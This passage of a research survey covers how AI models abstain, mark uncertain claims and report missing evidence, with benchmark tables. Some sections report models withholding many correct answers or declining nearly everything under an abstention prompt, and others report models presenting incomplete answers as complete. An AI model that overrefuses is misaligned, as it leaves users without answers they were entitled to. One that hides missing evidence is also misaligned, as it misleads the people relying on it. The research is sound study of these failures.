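| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the errors in three models and a third in the fourth, but all four models look worse with it when judged by accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the marking scheme in the question itself. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. This gain came mostly from the penalty itself, because the safeguard also raised scores when the penalty applied but the question did not mention it. Stating the penalty also led models to abstain more without the safeguard, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

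Abstaining makes no sense under an open rubric with no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the safeguard there with a step that picks the better of the two answers. That step also won, but the result did not test the original safeguard.

The wider argument is open to several objections. The proof identifies the best strategy for a test-taker, but leaderboard incentives can affect models only through developers' choices. Kalai and colleagues assert that this happens but do not measure how much guessing it causes. Their experiment changed the prompts and marking of trained models, and did not train a model under a penalty. The reinforcement learning results from Gu and colleagues offer the argument some support, although models rewarded for abstaining still missed many of the gaps.

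Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Real users rarely state a penalty, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Also, marking that allows only right, wrong and abstain has no category for "I would guess £14.50" or for an answer that gives two supported parts and leaves the third open.

Their theory also explains why guessing starts before benchmarks have any influence. In a simplified setting, a calibrated model's error rate on facts after pretraining is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result concerns what a model could learn from training, so it applies to a stranger's birthday but not to a digit hidden by a coffee stain.

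### What the score has to get right

A selector only has to rank answers well to trade coverage for lower risk. Halving every confidence in the ten-answer table would halve the thresholds and leave coverage and risk unchanged. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues left temperature scaling out of their comparison in *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) because it does not change the ranking.

Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of questions by confidence when every question has two candidate answers, but it can change the ranking when there are more. Suppose the top answer to one question leads its only rival by 2 logits, and the top answer to another leads each of 100 rivals by 7. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.92, but at T = 2 they are about 0.73 and 0.25. The practical effect seems small. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*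 (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2026) found that temperature scaling improved selective prediction consistently but only slightly.

Calibration matters when someone treats the threshold as a probability. With a penalty of 9 for an error, the rule is to answer only when confidence is above 0.9. The model in the ten-answer table would then give its first four answers, three right and one wrong, and score −6, when abstaining throughout would have scored zero. All four models that Kalai and colleagues tested also scored below zero without the safeguard when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9.

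A developer with labelled examples can avoid this problem by ignoring the score's intended meaning and choosing a threshold at which the risk measured on those examples is acceptable.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Measured risk can mislead on a small sample. The three most confident answers in the table are all correct, but a selector with a true risk of 63% would have three correct answers in a row 5% of the time.

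Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to allow for chance. The developer sets a target risk r and an acceptable probability of failure δ, such as 5%, and collects labelled questions that played no part in training. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the n answers above it and the k errors among them. It then finds the true risk b at which so few errors would be a rare piece of luck:

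P(k or fewer errors in n answers, if the true risk is b) = δ

The threshold qualifies if b is no higher than r. The method searches for the lowest qualifying threshold by repeatedly halving the range. It divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries, because each one is another chance for a threshold to qualify by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk at the chosen threshold is then at most r.

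Strict guarantees need a lot of data. If there are no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Certifying a risk of 1% with δ = 5% then takes 299 error-free answers for one threshold, or 528 if the method tries ten.

The guarantee also assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Suppose the held-out photographs are all clean and the risk at the chosen threshold is 2%. In use, 30% of the photographs hide something that the question needs. The model's confidence doesn't react, and half of its answers to those questions are wrong. If equal shares of both kinds pass the threshold, the risk is

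0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 50% = 16.4%

Collecting more clean photographs would tighten the bound on the 2% without doing anything about the 16.4%.

How much the risk rises depends on how the confidence score changes. In the video study, the error rate at a fixed threshold stayed steady. But on pages that named only a disease family, token probability fell far less than accuracy.

A developer can restore the guarantee by including partial evidence among the held-out examples in the same proportion as users will send it, but often nobody knows that proportion in advance. A separate threshold for each kind of evidence would avoid this problem only if the system could identify which kind it has.

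### Abstention in visual question answering

Whitehead and colleagues brought selective prediction to visual question answering in 2022. The best models they tested correctly answered more than 70% of the questions in VQA v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. But when the selector used only the probability of the top answer, those models could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions at 1% risk.

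Whitehead and colleagues then trained a small network as the selector. It takes as input the model's internal representations of the image, the question, the two combined and the answer, and predicts how correct the answer is. For one model, this raised coverage at 1% risk from 6.8% to 15.6%.

Part of the difficulty at such a strict limit comes from the scoring. Ten people answered each question, and an answer must match at least four of theirs for full credit. An answer that three people gave therefore counts as slightly wrong, even if the photograph allows several descriptions.

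Wieczorek and colleagues tried to improve the model's own confidence instead of adding a selector. Ordinary training finds a single value for each weight in the network. Their variational method learns an average and a variance for each weight. To answer a question, it draws 64 sets of weights, runs the model with each, and takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the top answer's probability. The score is

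g = μ − σ

Two answers with a mean probability of 0.9 thus get different scores if one's probability varies by 0.02 across the draws and the other's by 0.2. In one example, a conventionally trained model counts one cut slice of food when there are nine, and assigns its answer a probability of 0.987. The variational model gives the same answer with a probability below 0.6, so it abstains.

For BEiT-3 large, the strongest model in the study, coverage on VQA v2 at 1% risk rose from 32.2% with ordinary training to 37.1% with the variational method. Accuracy stayed at about 79%, which is roughly the coverage a perfect selector could reach. The ordinary version of BEiT-3 already had about twice the coverage of the 2022 system, so better base models have probably contributed more than better abstention methods. At 5% risk, the variational method raised coverage only from 63.2% to 64.7%.

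The 64 runs take a lot of computation. A single run with the average weights achieved 35.4% coverage at 1% risk on VQA v2, but on NLVR2, which asks whether a statement about a pair of images is true, it reduced coverage from 41.1% to 31.1%. All 64 runs together raised it to 49.2%. An ensemble of three conventionally trained models did as well as the variational method on VQA v2, at 37.0%, but all three models must be trained.

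These figures use the threshold that works best on the test questions, which Wieczorek and colleagues call a weakness of the measure. A deployed system has to fix its threshold beforehand, so it may exceed the risk limit or answer fewer questions.

### Looking again before abstaining

A selector that abstains on every doubtful answer may miss evidence that is plainly in the image. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is unsure how many colours a tiled floor has. When asked which colours the tiles are, the model confidently answers "red and white", so the answer to the first question is two.

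Their method, ReCoVERR, looks for such clues when the model's confidence is below the threshold:

1. A language model writes follow-up questions about the image, ten at a time for up to ten rounds, and the vision-language model answers them.
2. The system keeps an answer only if its confidence is at least 1 minus the risk tolerance, and if reversing it would change the support for the original answer by at least 0.2.
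3. If the clues together support the original answer with a probability of at least 0.9, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

Clues can also count against an answer. One model matched the colours of a bus to the British flag, but the follow-up answers showed that the bus was yellow and blue, so the system abstained.

Srinivasan and colleagues chose their thresholds on separate calibration data, so their results show what risk the systems actually ran. This table covers A-OKVQA, whose questions also require general knowledge:

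| Model | Risk tolerance | Simple threshold: coverage | Simple threshold: risk | ReCoVERR: coverage | ReCoVERR: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 10% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 26.0% | 14.3% |
| BLIP2 | 20% | 24.1% | 14.9% | 47.3% | 21.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 25.1% | 9.3% | 33.5% | 10.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 20% | 57.7% | 17.2% | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 25.1% | 8.2% | 45.4% | 11.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 59.3% | 16.5% | 72.7% | 19.5% |

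ReCoVERR always answered more questions than the simple threshold, but its risk was also higher and exceeded the 10% tolerance with all three models. For BLIP2, the higher risk accounts for most of the apparent gain at 10%. ReCoVERR answered 26.0% of the questions at a measured risk of 14.3%, while the simple threshold, set to the looser tolerance, answered 24.1% at 14.9%. The improvement for LLaVA-1.5 looks more genuine.

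The thresholds also carried over unevenly to other tasks. On OK-VQA, another set of general-knowledge questions, Srinivasan and colleagues kept the settings from A-OKVQA and a risk tolerance of 20%. The simple threshold stayed within that tolerance, with risks of 15.4% and 18.5% for two models, but ReCoVERR exceeded it, with risks of 25.7% and 22.8%.

Follow-up questions help when the picture contains the answer in another form. For example, if the stained receipt also shows that the passenger paid £20.00 and got £5.50 back, the fare must be £14.50. More questions will not reveal the digit if nothing else on the receipt depends on the fare.

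Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, check the evidence that a model offers for its answer. The model has a zoom tool and submits the parts of the image it enlarged, along with its reasoning. A small selector, built on a model with four billion parameters, then estimates whether the answer is correct, whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image, and whether the answer fits the crops. The confidence is a weighted sum:

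g = 0.6 × correctness + 0.3 × location + 0.1 × fit

The training labels for location come from boxes that mark the relevant objects. A crop counts as well placed if it covers at least 75% of the box, or an average of at least 75% if there are several boxes. Another vision-language model supplies the labels for fit, and people agreed with it on 92% of 200 samples.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector only on answers from a small open model, Pixel-Reasoner, and then also used it on two commercial models without further training. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the coverage of a selector trained on correctness alone, and the second is the coverage of SIEVES:

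| Test | Risk | Pixel-Reasoner | o3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (details in large images) | 5% | 1.4% → 9.7% | 0.0% → 23.1% | 40.7% → 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k (high-resolution images) | 1% | 0.0% → 2.3% | 1.0% → 8.0% | 4.5% → 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (charts, aerial images) | 5% | 0.0% → 4.0% | 0.1% → 1.7% | 1.2% → 12.2% |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | 20% | 0.1% → 7.6% | 0.0% → 11.7% | 0.0% → 8.1% |
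| AdVQA (questions written to fool models) | 10% | 0.2% → 2.8% | 3.8% → 8.2% | 32.5% → 33.3% |

SIEVES was better in all 15 cases, and it works without access to a model's token probabilities. Gemini 3 Pro's result on V* is the most striking but the least meaningful, because the model was already right on 94.3% of the questions and needed to drop hardly any answers to bring the risk down to 5%. The gains are also smaller at looser risk limits. Averaged over seven limits from 1% to 30%, Gemini 3 Pro's coverage on HR-Bench-8k rose only from 80.1% to 80.8%.

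Of these tests, VizWiz comes closest to measuring answers from partial evidence, since many of its photographs are blurred or badly framed. Gemini 3 Pro answered 43.6% of its questions correctly. At 20% risk, a perfect selector could therefore have answered about 54% of the questions, but SIEVES answered 8.1%.

An alternative is to sample five answers and measure how well they agree, but this takes about five times as much compute. At 5% risk on V*, its coverage averaged 59.4% over the available models, compared with 42.6% for SIEVES. On HR-Bench-8k, MME-RealWorld-Lite and VizWiz, it had no coverage at the risk limits in the table, while SIEVES had between 2.9% and 7.6%. Weighting each sampled answer by its SIEVES score beat both methods on all four tests.

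### Right answers withheld

A system that abstains too often can have very low risk but be almost useless. At a risk tolerance of 10%, the simple threshold made BLIP2 withhold 94% of its correct answers on A-OKVQA.

Moving a threshold to new data can cause the same problem. Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose thresholds on one set of questions, using a marking scheme of +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to o3's answers on the five tests above. SIEVES averaged 12.2 marks per 100 questions, compared with 6.6 for the selector trained on correctness alone.

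However, o3 was right on 82.0% of HR-Bench-8k, so it would have scored 46 marks per 100 questions by answering everything, compared with 17.9 for SIEVES. On VizWiz, answering everything would have lost roughly 59 marks, whereas SIEVES gained 6.3. The threshold therefore prevented many errors on unclear photographs but discarded many right answers on clear ones.

Instructions can also make a model abstain too much. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tested LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, on UNK-VQA, a multiple-choice test in which some questions have no answer in the image and "Unanswerable" is one of the options. The table compares a prompt that encourages abstention with two other methods:

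| Method | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Threshold on P(True) | 30.4% | 48.5% |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% |

The prompt made the model decline nearly everything. Someone who looked only at the unanswerable questions would have called it a great success.

Hasanov and colleagues propose steering, which changes the model's internal activations before it answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find the features most active when the model correctly abstained and those most active when it correctly answered. When the model is in use, they strengthen the abstention features and weaken the answering features, and they make both changes larger if the abstention features are already active.

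On UNK-VQA, steering's advantage over a simple P(True) threshold was only one or two points on each measure. The results on MM-UPD, which pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, depended on what made the question unsolvable. When the question did not suit the image, steering got both versions right in 57.6% of pairs, compared with 54.9% for the best threshold method. When the only problem was that the right option was missing, steering got both right in 30.2% of pairs, compared with 41.3% for the best threshold method. A stained receipt is probably closer to the second case, since the question suits the photograph.

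### One score for the whole answer

Even an ideal selector of this kind makes one decision about the entire answer. Suppose a model reads the stained fare as "£14.50". It has a probability of 0.99 for each visible character and 0.1 for the hidden digit. If the readings are independent, the whole fare is right with a probability of

0.99⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.095

A confidence threshold of 0.5 withholds the whole answer, including the "£1" and ".50". A threshold low enough to release those characters also releases the guessed digit. The applicant's three-part question has the same problem.

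Chow's rule can also be applied to parts of an answer. Applied to each character separately, with the same threshold of 0.5, it keeps five characters and leaves one open, which gives "£1?.50". The system needs a usable confidence score for each part to do this.

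## Marking unsupported claims in text answers

A system that marks only the doubtful parts of a text answer has to decide how large a part is. It could mark:

- a single token
- a span, a run of words that carries one piece of information, such as "6.5"
- a claim, a statement that someone could check on its own, such as "the course requires 6.5 in the English test"
- a part of the question, such as whether a 70% average is enough.

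A mark on a token, span or claim can only flag something that the answer contains. If the admissions assistant covers the degree and the English test but not grades, there is nothing to flag, and the applicant may not notice the omission. Marking each part of the question instead catches the omission, but someone has to list the parts first.

### Why tokens and whole answers make poor units

Token probability mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about fact. A model that has been given the English requirement might begin its answer with "You need", "The course requires" or "Applicants must have", each with a probability of about a third. Those low probabilities don't indicate whether 6.5 is right. Inside a name, token probabilities can instead be high even though the fact is uncertain. A model choosing between several astronauts might give "Neil" a probability of 0.4, but after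 writing "Neil" it will give "Armstrong" a probability near 1, so an average over the name hides much of the uncertainty.

Token probability suits the stained receipt better, because the model has to copy the characters and has no choice of wording.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, compare token, sentence and span scores on the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". Only the year is wrong, since she shared the physics prize in 1903. Token scores make "physicist" look somewhat doubtful, because other words could easily have come next. The score for the whole sentence is 0.52, on a scale where 1 is most uncertain, and a reader can't tell from it which part to check. The span scores are 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901".

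### How to score marks

Suppose an answer has ten claims, of which three are unsupported. The table compares four ways of marking it:

| What the system marks | Errors marked | Marks that fall on errors | Supported claims left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 3 | no marks | 7 of 7 |
| Every claim | 3 of 3 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 7 |
| One claim, an error | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 7 of 7 |
| Three claims, two of them errors | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 |

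A system can get a perfect result in any one column by doing something nearly useless, so a test has to report all three.

A system that deletes nine of the ten claims and keeps one supported claim has no errors left and no marks to get wrong, but it has also deleted six supported claims. The last column should therefore count supported claims against the claims a full answer would have contained, as well as against the claims that remain.

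Tests also differ in what they count as an error: a false claim, a claim that the model's other answers contradict, or a claim that the supplied material doesn't support. If the admissions assistant gives a correct grade requirement from its training rather than from the supplied material, the claim is unsupported but true, so a system trained to mark falsehoods should leave it unmarked.

### Splitting an answer into claims and scoring each

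Most confidence methods expect one short answer to one question. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, adapted 19 of them to long answers. Their most successful procedure works like this for an answer to "Who is George Orwell?":

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, then splits each claim again, because the first pass often leaves two facts in one sentence.
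2. For the claim "Orwell was born in 1903", a model writes a question that the claim would answer, such as "When was Orwell born?"
3. The model that wrote the long answer answers this question afresh.
4. If the new answer agrees with the claim, the confidence method scores the new answer. If it disagrees, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

A simpler variant generates the question but scores the original claim as its answer. The simplest variant treats the claim as an answer to "Who is George Orwell?", which doesn't suit a statement about one date.

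Bakman and colleagues tested the variants with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 50 requests for biographies and 50 questions on wider topics. Generating a fresh answer generally worked best and using the original question worked worst. Averaging over five questions per claim helped in nearly every case. The methods were still noticeably worse at ranking errors than on short trivia questions, and worse on the wider topics than on biographies.

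A system also needs a threshold above which it marks a claim. In a separate test on short answers, Bakman and colleagues chose thresholds to catch a given share of errors and measured how far the actual share missed the target. For P(True) on Llama-3-8B, the average miss on trivia questions was 3.5 percentage points when the threshold came from other trivia questions and 25.5 points when it came from mathematics problems. The increase was smaller for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary: its average miss rose from 3.5 to 7.3 points.

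Checking an answer with 15 claims and five questions per claim takes 75 further answers, and some of the 19 methods sample each of those several times.

### SpanUQ: finding and scoring spans in one pass

SpanUQ, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, pays most of that cost once, during training. For each of about 20,000 prompts, a model wrote a main answer and 20 more answers with some randomness. A second language model split the main answer into claims, recorded which words carried each one, and judged whether each of the 20 other answers supported it, contradicted it or did not mention it. The uncertainty label is

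u = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

If 12 answers support a claim, three contradict it and five don't mention it, u is 3/15, or 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network to predict these labels from the model's internal activations alone. For Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, the network averages the activations from layers 22, 24 and 26. It has 32 slots, each of which can predict where a span starts and ends and estimate whether the span is real. The spans can overlap. For each span, the network combines information from the words inside it, predicts a distribution over u, and uses the distribution's mean as the score. A second round refines these estimates. The network adds less than 3% to the time of the model's own pass.

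The table shows how well several methods separated high-disagreement spans from the rest on Qwen3-14B:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 0.939 |
| Simple classifier on the same activations, given the correct span boundaries | 0.881 |
| SelfCheckGPT, one score per answer from ten samples | 0.808 |
| Average token entropy within the span | 0.603 |
| P(True), one score per answer | 0.526 |

SpanUQ's AUROC was between 0.908 and 0.944 on four other models, each with its own trained network. It found 97% of the labelled spans, and 86% of the spans it proposed matched a labelled one, though a match required only modest overlap.

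These labels come from the model's disagreement with itself, so a stricter check uses facts. Five people judged 2,000 spans and found 18.6% of them wrong. Zhang and colleagues report the error rate that remains after removing the most uncertain spans. If a system marked those spans instead of removing them, the same figures give all three measures from the previous table:

| Spans marked | Error rate in the unmarked text | Errors marked | Marks that fall on errors | Correct spans left unmarked |
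|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 55% | 51% | 88% |
| 40% | 7.9% | 75% | 35% | 68% |
| 60% | 6.3% | 86% | 27% | 46% |

Marking a fifth of the spans catches over half of the errors, and about half of the marks are false alarms. Marking the same number at random would catch 20% of the errors, and 80% of the marks would be false alarms. The gain is useful, but a reader who takes unmarked text as safe would still be wrong about one span in ten.

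Like other methods based on agreement between samples, SpanUQ misses errors that the model repeats every time. If the admissions assistant wrote in all 20 answers that 70% is enough, the claim would get a label of 0 although the material never mentions grades. Disagreement can also be a false alarm, since 22.3% of the spans with high disagreement were factually correct. And the method needs access to a model's activations, which most commercial services don't provide.

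### Dropping claims until a guarantee holds

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into claims, score each one, remove those that score below a threshold and join the rest into a new answer. They choose the threshold so that the remaining claims are all correct with a set probability. Their best scoring method counts how many times a claim reappears in five further sampled answers.

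To set the threshold, people first check the claims in n calibration answers. In each answer, the threshold has to exceed the score of the highest-scoring false claim. This gives n minimum thresholds, one per answer. For an acceptable failure rate α, the method sorts them from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine calibration answers and α = 0.2, this is the eighth. A tenth answer of the same kind also has a minimum threshold, which is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are put in order. It falls at or below the chosen threshold in eight cases out of ten, so

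P(every remaining claim is right) ≥ 1 − α

The argument doesn't require good scores. If the scores are poor, the threshold rises and the system drops more true claims along with the false ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets and checked the claims by hand. On biographies, only about a quarter of the original answers were free of errors, and raising that share to about 80% required dropping around half of the claims. On Google queries, raising it by about 15 percentage points required dropping a quarter of the claims. A similar gain on mathematics problems required dropping only about a tenth.

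The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each answer. Suppose 80 of 100 questions have full evidence, and 95% of their filtered answers are entirely right. The other 20 have partial evidence, and only 20% of their filtered answers are entirely right. In total, 76 + 4 = 80 answers are right, so an 80% guarantee holds even though four in five answers to the partial-evidence questions are faulty.

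The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, the share of fully correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, although some of that variation must come from testing on only 25 answers. New questions also have to resemble the calibration questions, as they do for the selective prediction thresholds. And an empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee does not ensure that answers are useful.

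The bigger drawback for readers is that they aren't told when claims have been deleted. For example, a GPT-4 biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy included a date and place of birth. The filtered version omits both, without indicating that they received low scores. A system could instead keep the low-scoring claims and mark them, and the guarantee would then cover the unmarked text.

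The theory also allows a system to weaken a claim instead of dropping it, for example by giving Abraham Lincoln's birthplace as Kentucky rather than naming a town. On the stained receipt, "between £10 and £20" would be a weaker claim that is certainly right. The version that Mohri and Hashimoto tested only drops claims.

In this method, a claim counts as correct if it follows from a chosen reference, which can be any text. If people checked the calibration answers against the supplied material instead of the web, the guarantee would limit unsupported claims instead of false ones, which would be closer to what is needed when the evidence is partial.

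### Training models to write the marks themselves

A model can also express doubt as it writes, without a separate scorer. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe two obstacles: models seldom do this in long answers, and when they do, they often doubt things they could have answered correctly.

The training uses the model's own mistakes. A second language model splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia or web results. It rewrites some of the false claims as admissions of uncertainty, so that a wrong birth date becomes "I am not sure when she was born", and reassembles the answer. The model first learns to imitate these corrected answers. It then learns from comparisons that rank the corrected answer above the original, and the original above a deliberately bad version. The bad version marks the true claims as uncertain and leaves the false ones unchanged.

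The table shows average claims per answer for Mistral-7B before and after training. The last column gives the share of doubts about facts that the model got wrong when asked directly:

| Questions | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Doubts after training | Well-placed doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 81% |
| LongFact (38 topics) | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 55% |
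| WildHallu (subjects from real chats) | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 62% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that training preserves the amount of information, but the counts of correct claims don't support this. On LongFact, the model lost 6.6 correct claims per answer while removing about 2.5 incorrect ones. The trade-off was much better on biographies, but only six expressions of doubt replaced the 21 errors that disappeared, so most of the errors were removed, as in conformal factuality, rather than marked as uncertain.

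Training made the doubts more specific. Models only prompted to express uncertainty tended to write that they had no detailed information about someone's early life, but could still give a wrong birth date. The trained models more often identified the birth date as missing. People rated the trained model's answers most helpful when the training examples expressed doubt about roughly 20% of claims, and less helpful at 60%.

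*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trains models to express degrees of doubt, such as "I am 70% sure", in long answers. A reader uses the answer to forecast the answers to related questions, and training rewards text that makes those forecasts better calibrated. Because human forecasts are expensive, training uses simulated readers. The paper reports that real people's forecasts were also better calibrated, with accuracy at least comparable to that of models trained for factual accuracy. It also reports improvements on scientific questions and biographies that were not part of the training.

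Models are hard to compare on open requests such as "Tell me about this film", because each answer can cover different facts and leave out those the model would get wrong. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists the facts that each long answer must cover, such as the director, running time and release date. The benchmark has about 4,000 such requests on people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects, with a separate short question for every fact. A fact counts as unknown to a model if the model gets the short question wrong in all five attempts.

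All ten models were instructed to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. In long answers, GPT-4 did so for 6.0% of the facts it didn't know, the highest rate, compared with 1.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8% for Llama-3-70B. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Training helped, at a price. These are the results for long answers from Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Unknown facts marked | Marks on unknown facts | Known facts stated correctly | Facts handled properly |
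|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1.1% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 50.7% |
| Instruction and ten examples | 12.5% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 51.5% |
| Training on long answers | 40.7% | 59.6% | 57.6% | 51.1% |
| Training on long and short answers | 34.2% | 56.1% | 65.7% | 53.6% |

The last column counts a fact as handled properly if the model had the knowledge and stated it correctly, or lacked the knowledge and indicated that. Training hardly changed this result. The trained models marked far more of the facts they lacked, but they also failed to state more of the facts they had, which nearly cancelled the gain. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false statement is than a missing one, as in selective prediction.

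### Scoring each part of a question

LoGU and UNCLE test whether a model can detect the limits of its memory. When a model answers from supplied material, the material sets the limit, and Mohammadi tested part by part whether models stay within it.

The pilot has five scenarios on immigration, studying abroad and software, each with a three-part question. One is the admissions scenario, and the other four are about the UK's health surcharge, the cost of a master's degree, the rights of a visa holder's family, and software that applies for jobs. Each scenario comes with six versions of the reference material. Three cover a single part, one covers the first two parts, one covers the first and third, and one covers all three. That makes 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

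The incomplete versions make it easy to draw a wrong inference. One states that the visa holder pays the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to healthcare, but leaves out what the payment buys, so healthcare can seem to be free for everyone.

A language model judge gives each part one of six verdicts. A covered part can be correctly answered, answered with an unsupported claim added, or needlessly withheld. An uncovered part can be correctly withheld or filled with an unsupported claim. Refusals on safety or policy grounds have their own verdict, so that a model doesn't look careful just because it refuses a lot.

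Claude-haiku-4-5 and llama3.1:8b answered every case five times, first with the material alone and then with an added instruction to use only the material and to say so where it did not cover a part. Claude-haiku-4-5 was also the first judge. Mohammadi then had a stronger model, claude-sonnet-5-5, judge the same answers:

| Model and prompt | Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim: haiku judge | Sonnet judge | Covered parts with an added claim: haiku judge | Sonnet judge |
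|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-haiku-4-5, material only | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| llama3.1:8b, material only | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| claude-haiku-4-5, with instruction | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| llama3.1:8b, with instruction | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The instruction nearly eliminated gap-filling, according to both judges. With it, claude-haiku-4-5 needlessly withheld none of the covered parts, and llama3.1:8b withheld 7% of them. So both models could mostly distinguish what the material covered from what it didn't, but without the instruction they answered the uncovered parts too.

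Most of the remaining cases were strengthening, in which the answer states a claim more firmly than the source does. "Most programmes require 6.5" became a flat requirement of 6.5. A statement that many job sites prohibit bots became a plain "no", and a lawful basis "such as consent or a contract" became a need for explicit consent. The flat requirement of 6.5 would mislead an applicant to a programme that requires 7.0, because it looks as if it came straight from the material. A system that checks only whether the material mentions each topic would not flag it.

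Strengthening is also hard to judge because an answer may overstate its source only slightly, whereas it is easy to tell whether a model answered. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of the instructed answers without seeing the verdicts and agreed with the haiku judge on 20 and the sonnet judge on 22. Some of the disagreements were Mohammadi's own mistakes. An earlier check, under rules that had no verdict for added claims, found agreement on 28 of 30.

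The comparison between the models also depended on the judge. Without the instruction, the haiku judge scored claude-haiku-4-5 ten points higher than llama3.1:8b on the share of parts handled correctly, while the sonnet judge's scores showed no clear difference. The haiku judge may have favoured its own answers, but it was also more lenient towards both models, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

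RAGAS, a common automatic score for faithfulness to a source, did not help either. It measures the share of statements that the source supports, and it counts "I don't have that information" as unsupported. It therefore penalized all 20 responses that Mohammadi tested, including five that contained no unsupported claim. Tuning a model on such a score would train it not to mark missing information.

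These results come from 30 cases and two fairly small models. One author wrote the cases and the rules and did all the hand labelling. With the instruction, claude-haiku-4-5 scored nearly perfectly under the first judge, so the cases are probably too easy for stronger models.

The pilot also gives full credit to answers that don't point out missing information. An answer that covers the degree and the English test but never mentions grades scores as well as one that also says the material doesn't cover grades. The pilot therefore measures whether models avoid unsupported claims, but not whether they tell the reader what the material leaves out.

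### When the reader cannot see that evidence is missing

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) treats failing to mention missing evidence as the main failure. In its tasks, a system works for someone who is allowed to see only some of the documents. The system obeys the access rules, but its answer can still suggest that it has seen them all.

In one task, the user asks whether a company should go ahead with a deal. The visible documents suggest proceeding with caution, but a restricted memo that the system can't open reveals a large uninsured liability that should stop the deal. One visible document states that it leaves out restricted material, so the system has a warning. The system should withhold the recommendation and report which evidence is missing, where it is, and which conclusions it affects.

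There are 72 tasks of this kind, split equally among business deals, compliance audits and security incidents. In 58 of them, important evidence is out of reach. In the other 14 the user may see it, which penalises a system that always claims to lack something. Half of the tasks allow a partial answer when evidence is missing, and the other half require the system to withhold one. The main measure is

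unsafe completeness rate = incomplete tasks answered as if complete, with no correct gap report / all incomplete tasks

A separate score from 0 to 1 compares the gap report with the correct list of missing evidence, restricted areas and affected conclusions.

Tallam first ran three simple programs. Their scores follow from how they work, but they show what the measures can distinguish:

| Program | Unsafe completeness | Answer score | Gap-report score |
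|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the visible documents without comment | 100% | 0.58–0.67 | 0.13–0.29 |
| Gives the same answers with a warning | 0% | 0.58–0.67 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Reports gaps fully and withholds answers where required | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two programs have identical answer scores, so a test of accuracy alone would miss the difference between them.

Tallam also tried five language models on the deals and audits. Only two presented an incomplete answer as complete, both on the deals. Claude Haiku did this in six of the 21 incomplete tasks (28.6%) and GPT-4o in one. Only the three Claude models attempted the security incidents. None of them presented an incomplete answer as complete there, but Haiku withheld its answer in 21.4% of the cases where a partial one would have been acceptable.

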